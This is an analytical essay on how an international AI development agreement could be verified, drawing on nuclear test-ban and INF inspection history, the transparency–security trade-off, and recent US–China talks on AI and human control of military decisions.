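The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, revived the offer in December 1962, apparently because of a misunderstanding. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes two conversations, held without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. The Soviets came away believing Dean would accept two to four inspections, but Dean said he had suggested eight to ten. President Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that eight to ten was already a large concession from the 12 to 20 the United States had been insisting on. In April 1963 the press reported a British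 and American compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year (Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*).

Scientific evidence mattered in this dispute, but it could not determine how many inspections were needed. The American government said that the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests of less than five kilotons. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, from March 1963, objected that better seismology had made the demand for inspections look unwarranted. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought inspections were still necessary because so little was known about Soviet earthquakes. Even administration officials disagreed about the number.

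A simple calculation shows why an expert could not have settled it. Suppose instruments record 50 doubtful tremors a year and five of them are secret tests. Inspectors who visit three of the 50 at random have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and with seven visits they have a 55% chance. Choosing the most suspicious tremors would improve their chances, but they still could not be certain of finding a test. An expert can calculate these odds, but politicians had to judge whether a 28% risk of exposure would deter the Soviet Union and how much an undetected test would harm the United States. In an August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, Daley describes both numbers of visits as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

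Khrushchev ended the argument in July 1963 by refusing even one inspection. According to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, he compared American promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. The negotiators then agreed in ten days on a ban that needed no inspections. It covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which outsiders could detect, but not underground tests.

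The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, which was its main purpose. But testing continued underground for three decades, and Kennedy had promised his military chiefs an extensive programme of underground tests in return for their support. An AI treaty that covered only what outsiders can see might similarly limit the largest training runs while encouraging developers to get more out of smaller ones.

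### The risk of letting inspectors in

Khrushchev's fear of spying was more than an excuse if the political scientists Coe and Vaynman are right. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), they point out that any state can prove it is keeping an agreement by letting the other side look everywhere. If secrecy were the only obstacle to arms control, rivals would do this far more often, because it costs much less than an arms race. They argue that states refuse because the same access would help an enemy attack them.

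In their model, one state could secretly arm and the other watches for it. An agreement that relies only on spies and satellites can work if:

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ δ × λ × *G* − *k*

- *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. The watching state can use these savings to reward compliance, so a cheat could lose up to this amount.
- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds before the other side can react.
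- τ is the chance that the other side detects the attempt.
- *G* is what the cheat gains from the new weapons, compared with being caught, and *k* is the cost of the attempt.
- δ measures how much the states value the future, and is close to 1 if they are patient.

The left side of the formula is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain. If δ is 1, *S* is 10, *G* is 40, *k* is 1 and λ is 10%, the agreement works if the chance of detection is at least 22%. If spies and satellites can't detect cheating that reliably, the watching state will ask for inspections.

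But inspections must also not reveal so much that the inspecting government would do better to break the agreement and attack. When inspections good enough to reassure one side would make the other unsafe, no agreement is possible, even though both would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

Detection also matters less when cheating works quickly. If λ in the example rises to 50%, the expected gain is 19 and the expected loss cannot exceed 10, so the agreement fails however good the monitoring is. Coe and Vaynman assume that λ is small because armies and fleets take years to build, but a training run can finish in weeks. If one run could give its owner a lasting advantage, the agreement would need monitoring that reveals the run before it finishes.

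Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to show how the trade-off can mislead inspectors. After the 1991 war, inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the security office that had concealed his weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office protected him, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had also penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took that as evidence of hidden weapons, which he no longer had. Coe and Vaynman even claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. Nobody can test that claim, but the case is a reason not to treat a refusal as proof of guilt.

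Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and the Admiralty did not want other countries to find out. The naval powers could still agree to limit battleships, because spies could easily see a huge ship that took years to build.

The 1987 INF treaty on medium-range missiles shows that better-designed inspections can sometimes give away fewer secrets. The United States at first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty gave inspectors access to a single production plant, where a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. The Soviet Union might still have hidden some violations, but the American government judged that it would learn enough.

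### What an AI inspector would learn

Inspectors of the invented state would learn much more than whether it had kept the treaty:

| What they check | What else they could learn |
|---|---|
| Chip records with addresses | Which sites to spy on or attack, and how much computing the state could mobilise in a crisis |
| Power readings | When developers train their models, and how often equipment fails |
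| Numbers of weights and training tokens | How a developer designs its models |
| Training code and data | The methods behind a developer's lead |
| Records of users' questions | Customers' private data, and which military or intelligence agencies use the site |

A developer would worry most about its code and model designs, because a competitor could use them immediately. A cloud company has promised its customers confidentiality. A government might object even to inspectors learning when its intelligence analysts used the chips, since a sudden increase in use could reveal a military operation.

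Daley argues that attempts to solve one of these problems can make another worse. Inspectors who want more certainty need more information, which exposes more secrets. Rules that protect secrets leave more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand stricter inspections. Better AI would help inspectors find a forbidden run, but it would also help them infer secrets from harmless-looking data, such as how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Inspectors could also store the data and analyse it years later with better systems, so a state can't know how much it is giving away.

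This is a real risk, but the INF sensor shows that improving one area need not harm another. Daley would build a similar safeguard, which the article calls "filterability", into an AI agreement. The inspected state could check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on, and the equipment would separate the answer about compliance from everything else. The jointly guarded computers described earlier, which release only "pass" or "fail", follow the same idea. Daley says it is conjecture whether such a system could withstand a determined government.

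Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing is more confident, and writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true of small, well-defined claims. A prototype Anthropic released in November 2026 can prove which model wrote a short answer, but nobody has a proof that covers everything 500,000 chips did in six months.

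Another way to protect secrets is to send inspectors who have no use for them. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that a country with leading AI companies could go easy on its own firms or use inspections to spy on rivals. It recommends Australia, which has no such companies, but admits that China would hardly regard an American ally as neutral. Coe and Vaynman also see promise in a third-party inspectorate, but only if both sides trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret. A state can lose that trust if spies penetrate the inspections, as the CIA did in Iraq.

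### Competing designs

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most demanding design, and it sets a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. All three of the invented state's runs would be illegal, since even run C is 69 times over the limit. Intelligence and police agencies would search for existing chips, and states would move all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored sites. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first, until engineers had developed tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips. The inspectors' first task would be to distinguish training from inference, so they would examine the records that customers and military users most want to protect.

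Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its technological lead, and that governments currently lack the political will for such a treaty. They consider these drawbacks acceptable because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. Readers who accept that figure may well agree, but a government that doesn't would have little reason to let in foreign inspectors permanently. Scher and colleagues therefore also describe how states could introduce the system in stages.

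Daley makes a more modest proposal, that the United States and China agree to warn each other of large training runs. Each would have to declare in advance any run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, but could train whatever it liked. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to falsify. A jointly run technical office would compare these records with the chip inventories and could ask for access to a site if they didn't match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

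All three of the invented state's runs would be legal under this agreement, and inspectors would only have to look for a fourth. That may be no easier to verify than a ban. With a reporting threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the 5% margin in the power readings could hide a run 16 times the threshold. But a mistake would do less harm than under a ban, because an undeclared run deprives the other side of a warning but doesn't by itself produce a forbidden model. Daley acknowledges that the idea depends on neither side expecting a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected to win the race outright would gain nothing from warning its rival.

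Harack and colleagues compare a wider range of agreements and conclude that states could verify many of them without speculative technology. The easiest to verify tend to be those that don't restrict anyone. For example, states could already check an arrangement to pool resources for a shared project, because such institutions normally show their members how they use the resources. States could also share chips or knowledge about AI risks, provided the giver could tolerate the risk of misuse.

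Harack and colleagues think five years of work would make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. The same work might also be enough for a system that detects and responds to AI emergencies. They expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then, because the devices move around and armed forces guard their secrets.

Nuclear policy specialists Panda and James McKeon say in *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026) that the available technology limited what nuclear inspectors could check, but domestic and international politics did more to prevent thorough verification. They expect the same for AI. They also warn against planning for the worst case. The test-ban talks support this warning, because an inspectorate that had to rule out every possible violation could never have been large enough.

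They advise doing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured an explosion at the other country's nuclear test site to compare their methods. In an AI version, American and Chinese engineers could install power sensors in the same data centre and try to hide a training run from each other. This would give away few secrets if they used an old model and public data.

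Some researchers from the two countries have begun to write about verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Chinese and Western authors published on 24 November 2026, examines how to turn general goals into specific claims that somebody can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The authors don't claim that the methods are ready, and say that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and contact with governments and companies. The study commits neither government to anything, but an inspection method that experts from both countries helped design would be easier to propose than one from a single side.

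### Where the two governments stand

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI but have not agreed to any inspections. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit. The United States had issued no matching statement when Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The two presidents agreed at the White House in September to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.

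US Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither an alert channel nor an exchange of test methods requires inspectors, and each side can decide what to reveal.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation unless a human is involved in the decision (The Straits Times). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), was more general. It reported Xi as saying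 that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

An earlier understanding was better documented. In November 2024, the White House issued a statement that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

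TechRadar's *Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* points out that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They would first have to define a "major" operation and decide how much a person must do. Even then, chip counts and power meters would not help. An officer who studies a plan for an hour and one who approves a computer's recommendation without reading it may leave the same entry in the log. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to see how the other side's command system works, which is among the last things an armed force would show a rival. The understanding may still be useful as a public standard, but for now each country has to rely on the other's assurances.

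An agreement to limit AI development looks further away. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips.

Some people in the industry want the government to prepare for one anyway. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and draw up joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI's abilities. Bessent's published agenda for the dialogue mentions testing methods and incident alerts, but not verification. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in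 Miami.
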